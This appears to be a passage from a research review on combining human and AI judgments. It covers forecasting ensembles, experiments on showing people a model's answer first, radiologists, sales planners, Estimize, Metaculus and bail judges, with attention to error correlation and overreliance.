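The Kickstarter study is the clearest case in which combining a model with a second model worked better than combining it with a human. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, while Gemini and the best expert together scored 0.67. The first pair's gain of 0.03 over Gemini alone was not statistically significant. But GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 on its own, was almost as accurate as Gemini, so averaging the two carried little risk. The expert was too much less accurate for averaging to help.

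Superforecasters may be a better match for current models. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to market prices as leading models did. That would make superforecasters a better second opinion than a model for anyone who already has the price, even if an AI system can be as accurate as they are. However, the result depends on the only round of superforecasts that ForecastBench has released.

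### What pooling recorded judgments cannot show

Any combination looks better than it is when its weights are chosen on the same cases used to score it. Even if a weaker forecaster adds nothing, fitting one weight to 30 cases will seem to reduce the MSE by about 3% on average, and fitting it to 113 cases by about 1%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* reports results for the best of 101 possible teams on the same 113 questions used to choose that team, so the gains are probably too high. Kerrigan, Yáñez, Zöller and the Bridgewater team avoided this problem by testing on cases they had left out of the fitting.

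Hindsight can also make combining look worse than it is. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* compares every combination with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which turned out to be the best model, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' ranking correlated at only about 0.54 with their ranking in the first test. A combination that loses to the best model in hindsight may still beat the model a careful person would have picked beforehand.

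Three of the positive results, from Steyvers et al., Kerrigan et al. and Yáñez et al., also rely on the same collection of distorted photographs, labelled by the same 145 people. Their agreement shows that the gain does not depend on one statistical method, but it is much weaker evidence than results from three separate groups of people would be.

Nobody knows how many similar tests found no gain. Anyone with a file of human and model answers can quickly try a dozen combining rules, and a paper reporting that none of them worked is harder to publish. The Kickstarter researchers registered their study and posted the predictions before the outcomes were known, which made it harder to hide a disappointing result, and they found no gain from adding people. One small study isn't enough to measure how biased the published record is, but it is a reason to expect the average gain across all such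 tests to be smaller than the published gains.

Recorded judgments also come from people who didn't know that a rule would later combine their answers with a model's. A manager who learns that their forecast will get a weight of 0.2 might put less work into it or exaggerate it to have more influence. Either response would change the errors that the weight was meant to fit.

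## Experiments on showing people the model's answer first

Combining separate judgments by rule requires people to record an answer before they see the model's, but people who work with a model usually see its answer before deciding. Several experiments have varied whether, or when, people see the model's answer. Seeing it can change how accurate each person is, how closely their errors follow the model's, and how accurate their pooled answers are. Individual accuracy can rise while pooled accuracy falls, so an experiment that measures only individual accuracy can miss the decline.

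### Seeing other people's estimates

The same thing happens in groups that have no model. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that letting people see one another's estimates narrowed the range of estimates without making the group's average more accurate. Individuals can still improve when this happens, because of how a group's error relates to its members' errors:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

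Suppose a group's estimates are 10 too high on average and have a standard deviation of 20. The average estimate has a squared error of 100, and the members' mean squared error (MSE) is 500. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the standard deviation falls to 10 and the members' MSE falls to 200, but the average is still 10 too high, so pooling the estimates gives no better a forecast than before.

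In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.9 before any social influence, 10.0 in the second round and 9.8 in the third, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange.

The group's average can also get worse. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn others' estimates typically move toward the more common ones. If the group is biased, its estimates then cluster around a wrong value, and the group appears to agree. However, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the research as conflicting, with some experiments finding clear benefits to groups and others finding herding.

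Unlike a colleague's estimate, a model's answer may be more accurate than that of anyone in the group. Seeing it can therefore improve both the members' answers and their average, but it also pulls everyone toward the same errors.

### Advice and unique human knowledge

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study "unique human knowledge", their term for what people know that an AI system does not. In a classification task, this corresponds to the cases that a person gets right and the AI gets wrong. People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. When the researchers simulated groups from the experimental data, groups working with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

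Advice can make each person's forecast more accurate but the group's combined forecast less accurate. For example, suppose ten people each have an MSE of 225, and a model has an MSE of 100 and errors uncorrelated with theirs. Everyone sees the model's forecast and gives it a weight of 0.69, which minimizes each person's own MSE.

| | MSE of one person | MSE of the average of ten, independent errors | MSE of the average of ten, error correlation 0.6 |
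|---|---|---|---|
| People who have not seen the model's forecast | 225 | 22.5 | 144 |
| People who have seen it | 69 | 50 | 62 |
| Separate forecasts combined with the model's, best weights | 69 | 18 | 59 |

If the ten people's errors are independent, their average is much more accurate than the model, so the model should get a weight of only 0.18 when the two are combined. But if each person gives the model's answer a weight of 0.69, their average does too. Seeing the model's answer therefore more than doubles the MSE of the group's average, even though it reduces each person's MSE by more than two thirds.

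If people's errors have a correlation of 0.6, advice helps the group too, because its members were already making many of the same mistakes. In this example, advice harms the group only if that correlation is below about 0.15. The loss that Fügener and colleagues found should therefore be largest where people bring different knowledge to a problem, and it may not occur among forecasters who all read the same news.

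Many decisions involve only one person and a model, so showing the model's answer first can't weaken a group's judgment. Knowledge that the person has and the model lacks still matters, because in a yes-or-no decision it is all the person can add.

Fügener and colleagues suggest reducing the loss by personalizing the advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups. Another option is to give advice less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested an algorithm that advised people on risk assessments only when it predicted that the advice would help, which was about a third of the time. People's assessments kept features unique to human judgment, which almost completely disappeared when people received advice on every case.

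Another option is to correct the group's answer afterward. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes collecting people's forecasts before and after they see the AI's, then moving the average of the later forecasts toward or away from the average of the earlier ones. In the example with independent errors, the best correction would move the later average 73% of the way back to the earlier one, reducing the MSE from 50 to 18. In three laboratory experiments, this method was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unassisted group and the assisted group.

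*Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* uses the size of each person's revision instead. The method averages the revised predictions of the people who changed their predictions least after seeing advice, since better-informed people have less reason to change their minds. Stubborn people also change their predictions very little, so the method depends on knowledge being the more common reason for small changes.

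### Radiologists who answered before or after seeing the AI

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested when to show AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise it. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

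| | AI alone | Radiologists who saw the AI first | Radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Share of present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Share of absent findings reported | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Answers that matched the AI's | | 91% | 89% |
| Agreement among radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who always answered "absent" would have been right 93% of the time. The rates of missed findings and false alarms are therefore more informative than overall accuracy. The AI raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists but missed slightly more findings.

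The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Their final accuracy was therefore within 0.7 percentage points of their accuracy without help, so the experiment comes close to comparing radiologists with and without AI. Seeing the AI's answers first may have made radiologists slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

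The effect on agreement is clearer. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 percentage points. For radiologists who answered first, the gap was 15 points, with 40% reported above the threshold and 25% below. They made nearly all their decisions before seeing any flags, so their gap mostly reflects real differences between the findings. Seeing the flag first likely accounts for the other 13 points of the 28-point gap.

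The flags influenced radiologists whether or not the AI was right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the AI's answers first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. For those who answered first, the figures were 94% and 66%. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement instead of error correlation, but if the AI was right on 94% of these findings, as it was overall, the correlation between its errors and the radiologists' (φ) was roughly 0.34 for those who saw its answers first and 0.25 for those who answered first. With so few radiologists, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not test whether pooling either group's answers with the AI's would have improved on the AI alone.

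Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer kept 95% of the answers that conflicted with it, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group. Their reluctance to revise would suit a hospital that planned to combine the two answers by rule, because it keeps them separate, but it is a disadvantage if the radiologist's answer is final. Recording a provisional diagnosis did not slow the work, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

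Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments, which used members of the public. Recording a prediction before seeing the model's answer slightly improved performance in one experiment, made no difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was much larger, and it also varied what the radiologists knew about the patient. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients. All of them saw the X-ray, and some also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Earlier tests had found the AI about as accurate as board-certified radiologists. The AI used only the X-ray, so the experiment could show how much radiologists gained from the clinical history, which the AI lacked.

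The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not improve them on average. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's probabilities with the ones they would have given if they had used the same information correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading.

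Agarwal and colleagues concluded that hospitals should usually give a case to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The Living Library's summary of the study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reports that they made an exception if the radiologists' mistakes can be corrected. Assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI avoids correlation neglect because nobody has to combine two answers, but the patient's history goes unused whenever the AI gets the case.

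### Advice compared with separate answers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people the AI's answer with a rule that keeps the answers separate. Under this rule, one person and the AI first answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. A second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, is brought in to decide only if they disagree. The result is always the same as a majority vote of the three.

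They applied the rule to recorded answers from 10 datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of about 4.5.

People with AI advice did worse because they rarely changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person under the rule chose the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. People with advice did better when the AI was wrong. They kept 80% of their own correct answers, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the rule gained more from the AI's correct answers than it lost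 from its mistakes.

The published differences also show that advice raised individuals' accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, for an overall improvement of about 3 points. These changes imply that advice raised the correlation (φ) between people's errors and the AI's by roughly 0.1, which made people less useful as a check on the AI even though they were more accurate.

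The comparison favours the rule in one respect, because the rule uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from the extra opinion rather than from keeping the answers separate. An experiment could distinguish the two effects by also giving people with AI advice a second person's opinion.

The rule's accuracy also depends heavily on who the second person is. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues could rank people by how accurate they were without AI. The rule did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when someone from the least accurate third broke the ties. When the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, the rule beat advice by 17 points for the least accurate people and 6 points for the most accurate.

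The rule does not always beat the AI alone. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. The rule would be right about 70% of the time according to the formula that Berger and colleagues give for independent errors, because the two people often outvote the AI when it is right. People who received an explanation with the AI's advice did better than the rule in only three of 16 conditions, all of them in this task. Using the AI's answers would have been the simplest way to improve accuracy there.

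### Advice from several AI systems

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 participants to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. The researchers chose cases that people were expected to get right 60% to 70% of the time without help. Participants recorded an answer, then saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their minds. Each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

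People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but people with five did no better than people with three. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so five advisers should have helped more. But all the advisers came from one statistical model trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably correlated. Five advisers may have helped no more than three because of this correlation or because people had trouble using so many opinions.

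Participants relied too much on advisers that all agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced this overreliance. When three advisers that are each 70% accurate all agree, they are right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but less often if they share errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites other experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. Adding more AI advisers could therefore make this mistake worse.

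### Forecasters who use a language model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether help from a language model makes a crowd's forecasts worse by making people think alike. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, an exchange rate and the computing power of the bitcoin network. Each person had one of three chatbots. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model, told not to give forecasts.

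The table gives the errors in standard units, so that the six questions are comparable.

| | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Error of the median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average individual error without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the median forecast without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

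With all six questions included, both assistants made individuals more accurate, and neither made the median forecast less accurate. Without the bitcoin question, the biased assistant still reduced individual error by 29%, but it nearly doubled the median forecast's error.

The biased assistant's own forecasts help explain this. When the researchers asked it directly, its forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%. They were probably still better than many people's wild guesses, so individual error fell. Wild guesses barely affect a median, so removing them did little to improve it, but the median rose when everyone's forecasts did.

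Schoenegger and colleagues analyzed the results without the bitcoin question only after seeing the data, so that analysis is weaker evidence than the main result. They had a plausible reason to leave the question out, since many participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. On that question, the biased assistant's tendency to forecast too high brought people closer to the correct answer.

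The experiment measured the accuracy of the median forecast, which does not show how similar people's forecasts or errors were. The control group also had a chatbot, so the results do not show how assisted people compare with people working alone. When the bitcoin question was excluded, the superforecasting assistant improved the median's accuracy by about a quarter. An accurate assistant can therefore help a crowd even if it makes the crowd's forecasts more alike.

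### When the model sees the human forecast

The model can also be shown people's forecasts. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model made its own forecast, then received the median human forecast and could revise.

GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The human medians shown to the models were more accurate than the human median from an earlier stage of the same tournament, which scored 0.19. But averaging the human and machine forecasts produced more accurate predictions than letting the models revise theirs. The models were given useful information from people but did not weight it correctly, much as people misweight advice from a model.

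Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt rather than from the human forecasts, because the models were not tested on reconsidering their answers without seeing the median. This does not affect the comparison with the average, which needed no second attempt and still did better.

These two models are now old, and newer ones may weigh human forecasts better. Byun and Wilder's results give some reason for doubt, because giving GPT-5 a summary of human forecasts made its errors more like people's. Their data has problems, but theirs is the only experiment here that directly measured error correlation with and without exposure. In that experiment, the model was given the human forecasts, rather than people being shown the model's.

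### What the average result leaves out

Most of the other experiments measured agreement or reliance, which can rise without people's errors becoming more like the model's. Fügener and colleagues came closer to measuring error correlation by measuring the knowledge that people had and the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists' information was related to the AI's, which was necessary to detect correlation neglect. For the other medical and classification experiments, the error correlation can be estimated only where results are given separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. The estimates from Fogliato and colleagues and Berger and colleagues both suggest that seeing the model's answer raised the correlation by about 0.1.

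A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but did not achieve complementarity, because they did worse than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. A hospital with an accurate model could take this as a reason to remove the radiologist from the decision.

That conclusion would go further than the evidence. Berger and colleagues note that in most research on people and AI, the person sees the AI's suggestion while deciding. A poor result could then mean either that the person had nothing to add or that they had useful information but combined it badly with the AI's answer. The average across such experiments cannot separate these two causes.

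An experiment could test whether seeing the model's answer makes people's answers less useful to a combined forecast. It would randomly assign people to answer with or without seeing the model's answer, then combine each group's answers with the model's using a formula with separate weights for each group. If only the combination with the group that hadn't seen the model's answer beat the model alone, seeing it would have destroyed useful information. If neither combination beat the model, people would have had little to add even without seeing its answer.

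## Evidence from forecasters, judges and reviewers at work

Workplace records show what experienced people do with a model's output when the results matter to them. But they rarely show what those people would have said without the model, or even whether they looked at its output.

### Weather forecasters and their guidance

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service give a probability of precipitation, and they can consult guidance, a probability calculated by a statistical system. Sangster and Manker (1986), in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, pointed out that the service's usual tables scored the guidance and the forecaster separately, so they didn't show how often it rained when the guidance gave 30% and the forecaster gave 50%. A joint table is needed to tell whether the forecaster adds anything to the guidance. Robert Clemen and Allan Murphy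 had already made one in 1985, with 13 classes of guidance probability and 11 classes of forecaster probability.

Sangster and Manker produced a smaller table from their own experiment, in which one of them forecast precipitation at 30 stations in the central United States on 62 days in the cool season of 1985–86. The table shows the most common combinations when the guidance gave 10% or 30%.

| Guidance | Forecaster | Number of forecasts | How often precipitation followed |
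|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 29 | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 388 | 7% |
| 10% | 30% | 140 | 21% |
| 30% | 10% | 35 | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 197 | 37% |
| 30% | 50% | 38 | 53% |

When the guidance gave a 30% chance of precipitation, precipitation was almost four times as common when forecasters raised the probability to 50% as when they lowered it to 10%. Their disagreements with the guidance were therefore informative. Their adjustments were less reliable when the guidance gave 10%. Forecasters who raised it to 30% were right to raise it but went about twice as far as they should have, and those who lowered it to zero were wrong to do so.

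A plain average of the guidance and the forecaster's probabilities would have been more accurate than either alone. Across the 838 forecasts for which the guidance gave 10% or 30%, the figures imply Brier scores of 0.145 for the guidance, 0.142 for the forecaster and 0.140 for the average. These gains are small, and one storm can affect many stations, so the forecasts provide less evidence than 838 independent ones would. The forecaster also worked from a newer weather model than the one behind the guidance, which may explain some of the improvement.

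Everyday forecasts are harder to interpret because a forecaster who has consulted the guidance gets credit for whatever the guidance got right. Murphy et al. discussed the role of such guidance in weather forecasting and called for controlled experiments on how forecasters combine information from different sources.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Companies often have to forecast sales of hundreds of products at once. Software extrapolates each product's past sales, and planners then adjust some of the figures for factors the software doesn't include, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers' planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer's planners adjusted 14% of weekly forecasts in one product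 group and 8% in another.

The table gives the average percentage error for the adjusted products, excluding the most extreme cases. An adjustment counts as large if it is above the median for its company and direction.

| Adjustments | Model's error | Error after adjustment | Error of repeating the last period's sales | Small adjustments in the right direction | Large adjustments in the right direction |
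|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% | 77% | 82% |

Downward adjustments made the forecasts much more accurate, and upward ones made them less accurate. Large adjustments were more often in the right direction than small ones. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a later article based on the same research, reports that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy.

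Percentage errors exaggerate the harm from upward adjustments, because a forecast that is too high can miss by any percentage of actual sales, while one that is too low can't miss by more than 100%. A few huge misses barely affect the median error. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced it slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the retailer's still doubled it, from 21.2% to 43.2%.

Planners could improve on the software without special knowledge if the software was poor. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales was more accurate than either the software or the planners, so a better model might have captured much of the improvement from the downward adjustments. The manufacturers' downward adjustments are stronger evidence of useful knowledge, because the adjusted forecasts were much more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the previous month's sales.

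### Whether a fixed mix beats the planner

Fildes and colleagues also tested Blattberg and Hoch's rule of weighting the model and the manager equally. Since the planners had started from the software's forecast, this means keeping half of each adjustment. The researchers compared this rule with one that uses regression to estimate how much of an adjustment to keep. The errors below come from later periods that they had not used to fit the regression.

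| Adjustments | Model alone | Adjusted forecast | Equal mix | Fitted rule | Share of adjustment kept by fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 0.45 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% | 0.99 |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% | 0.27 |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 0.62 |

The equal mix beat the planners' upward adjustments because those were too large, but it was less accurate than the model alone. For downward adjustments it did worse than the planners, because it halved changes that were about right or only somewhat too large. One weight for all adjustments is therefore a poor choice at these companies. A rule that treats the two directions differently did better, although for the manufacturers' upward adjustments even the fitted rule only about matched the model.

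The 49.3% figure looks too high. On a single set of cases, the average error of an equal mix can't exceed the midpoint of its two components' average errors, which is 41.2% here. The researchers may have removed different extreme cases from different columns. The mix's median error was 16.9%, slightly lower than the 18.3% for the manufacturers' downward adjustments. The retailer's results don't have this problem, and they show the mix doing worse on both measures.

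Fildes and colleagues also tried cancelling the smaller half of all adjustments. This increased the average error in three of the four groups, even though those adjustments were often in the wrong direction. Small downward adjustments usually moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough, so cancelling them removed an improvement.

Some of the recorded forecasts may not have been the planners' best guesses of demand. The retailer's staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much stock to hold, and staff who worry about running out will order more than they expect to sell. A fitted rule can correct for this habit even if its cause is unknown, but a researcher who treats the recorded figure as a planner's best guess will underestimate how well the planner judges demand.

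### Experts at a pharmaceutical company

Philip Hans Franses and Rianne Legerstee studied a Dutch pharmaceutical company that forecasts sales for each stock keeping unit (SKU), a single product as a warehouse counts it. Headquarters sends model forecasts to about 50 experts in local offices around the world, who then submit their own forecasts, knowing that the model uses only past sales. In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010), Franses and Legerstee found that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, which they attributed to experts putting too much weight on their own contribution. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011), they found that giving the adjustments less weight made the forecasts more accurate.

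Combining the experts' forecasts with the model's still seems to have improved on the model alone. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) looked for the best mix for each of 37 experts at 12 horizons, from one month to a year ahead. A mix of the two forecasts was best in 89% of the 444 expert-horizon pairs, the model alone in 6%, and the expert alone in 5%. The best weight on the model averaged about one half at every horizon.

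These weights were fitted to the same sales figures used to score them, but that alone would not produce this pattern. If an expert added nothing to the model, the best weight on the expert would be negative about half the time by chance, and a search limited to weights between zero and one would then put all the weight on the model. That happened in only 6% of cases. The evidence is still weaker than 444 independent results would be, because each expert appears 12 times.

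The best weight on the model also varied widely between experts. For forecasts one month ahead, it was 0 for two experts and 1 for two others. The experts' age and how often they moved away from the model in the wrong direction explained about a quarter of this variation. At several longer horizons, nothing the company knew about its experts helped predict their best weight, so equal weights are a reasonable default for a new expert.

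The experts' contribution is harder to identify. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) found that the adjustments were largely predictable. An expert's previous adjustments predicted the next one about three times as strongly as the model's past errors did, which looks more like habit than a response to news. In *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit* (2013), they reported that the experts' knowledge did not, on average, correspond to variables that the models systematically left out. Both results fit Franses's proposal that much of an expert's forecast follows an implicit formula.

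The company's records also don't show which experts used the model's forecast. In a survey of 42 such experts, described in Franses and Legerstee's *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (2011), only 20 said they took it as an input. For these experts, averaging their forecast equally with the model's halves their adjustment, so if accuracy improves, they had reacted too strongly to useful information. For experts who ignored the model, the same average combines two separately made forecasts, and an improvement means their errors partly differed from the model's. The data combine the two groups, so they can't show how seeing the model changed anyone's forecast.

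### Hiding earlier forecasts on Estimize

Estimize is a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Until late 2015, users could open a page showing past earnings, other users' forecasts and the current average (the consensus). Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, had the site's activity logs, so they knew who had opened the page before forecasting. Workplace-style records rarely show so directly whether forecasters had seen other people's forecasts.

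Between March 2012 and March 2015, people who had viewed the page made slightly more accurate forecasts than others forecasting the same earnings. But the non-viewers' average forecast was the more accurate consensus for 59% of 2,127 earnings announcements. Their forecasts varied more, which more than made up for their larger individual errors.

Da and Huang also estimated how much weight people gave their private information. Non-viewers gave it about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their own forecasts most accurate, and viewers about 1.2 times. Viewing therefore brought people closer to the best weight for an individual forecast. That weight is too low when the forecast will be averaged with many others, because the average already includes the information in the consensus but not the private information.

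People who knew little might have been the most likely to open the page, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. The site hid the information from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks and asked them for a blind forecast. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one that another user made at about the same time with the page visible. The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their consensus was significantly more accurate.

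After making a blind forecast, each user could see the page and revise the forecast. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones on 10 stocks, lost on two and tied on one. Thirteen stocks is a small sample, but the comparison is clean because the same people made both sets of forecasts moments apart.

Estimize began hiding the consensus from everyone in November 2015, and the consensus became more accurate over the following year. According to a summary from the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, the consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users could not see other estimates and 57% of the time when they could.

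Da and Huang's Estimize study is the closest field test of asking people to answer first, but it mainly hid other people's forecasts. Each time a later user moves toward the consensus, the average counts earlier forecasts again, so early mistakes persist. A model's forecast would add outside information, which could improve the average if the model were accurate enough. Da and Huang also evaluated only the simple average. Estimize knew what each user had seen, so giving extra weight to departures from the consensus by users who had seen it might have recovered some of the lost information.

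### Looking for language models' influence on Metaculus

Forecasters can also consult a model without leaving a record. Spiro, whose measurements of error correlation between language models appear earlier, tried to detect this on Metaculus after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each of 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after January 2023.

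The crowd's forecasts did move toward those of the language models, with a correlation of 0.20. That could have happened simply because both were moving toward the truth, so Spiro fitted a regression with a separate term for each:

change in crowd forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast).

The coefficient of 0.023 means that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecast, beyond its movement toward the outcome. This is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36), but a study of this size would detect a true effect of 0.023 only 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models' influence could still be as strong as the crowd's whole movement toward the outcome (0.061).

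The timing also makes the test less likely to find an effect. People had only about three months to start using ChatGPT, and the model forecasts came from systems that Spiro queried in 2025, which may differ from the answers ChatGPT gave in early 2023. Metaculus also uses a median, which might not move if only a minority of users copied a chatbot.

In another study, Spiro examined whether people and models overestimated the same kinds of events. Across five topics, the correlation between the crowd's average bias and the models' was 0.87 on questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 on later ones. Spiro suggests that models had learned human biases from their training data, and that forecasters may have begun to correct for those biases.

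Five topics are too few to support either idea. The later period had only eight technology questions and six health questions, and the fall in the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92 in a test that shuffled the data). The comparison also uses average bias by topic, so the crowd and the models could have the same bias while making unrelated errors on individual questions.

### Judges and missing outcomes

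After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, sometimes with the help of an algorithm's risk score. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 defendants.

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Defendants | Failed to return to court |
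|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 550 | 55 |
| Release | Detain | 150 | 45 |
| Detain | Release | 150 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 150 | Unknown |

The same records are consistent with a judge who is worse than the algorithm and with one who is much better, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. If they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation, 10% of the third group and 30% of the fourth would have failed to return. The judge would then have been right for 66% of all defendants and the algorithm for 72%, with a correlation between their errors (φ) of 0.30. But the judge may have detained people because of warning signs that were not among the algorithm's inputs. If 60% of the third group and 80% of the fourth would have failed to return, the judge was right for 81% of defendants, the algorithm was still right for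 72%, and φ was 0.18.

Comparing the accuracy of the judge and the algorithm requires less information than calculating their error correlation, which also depends on the fourth group. The judge and the algorithm are either both right or both wrong about each person in that group, so it doesn't affect which is more accurate. The judge is more accurate if more than 45 of the 150 people in the third group would have failed to return.

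Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by comparing bail judges. Courts assign cases to these judges almost at random, but some judges release more people than others. The more lenient judges release defendants similar to those whom stricter judges detain, so their cases show what happens when such defendants go free. This method works only if the judges' cases are comparable, and it requires extrapolation for defendants whom almost every judge detains.

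In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Some evidence indicated that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to highly salient events. Averaged over all the judges, human discretion would have looked simply harmful. A court that banned overrides would gain accuracy overall but lose what its best judges know. To keep that knowledge, the court would first have to identify those judges.

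### What a randomized trial can recover

Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge received a risk assessment for each case. Providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward.

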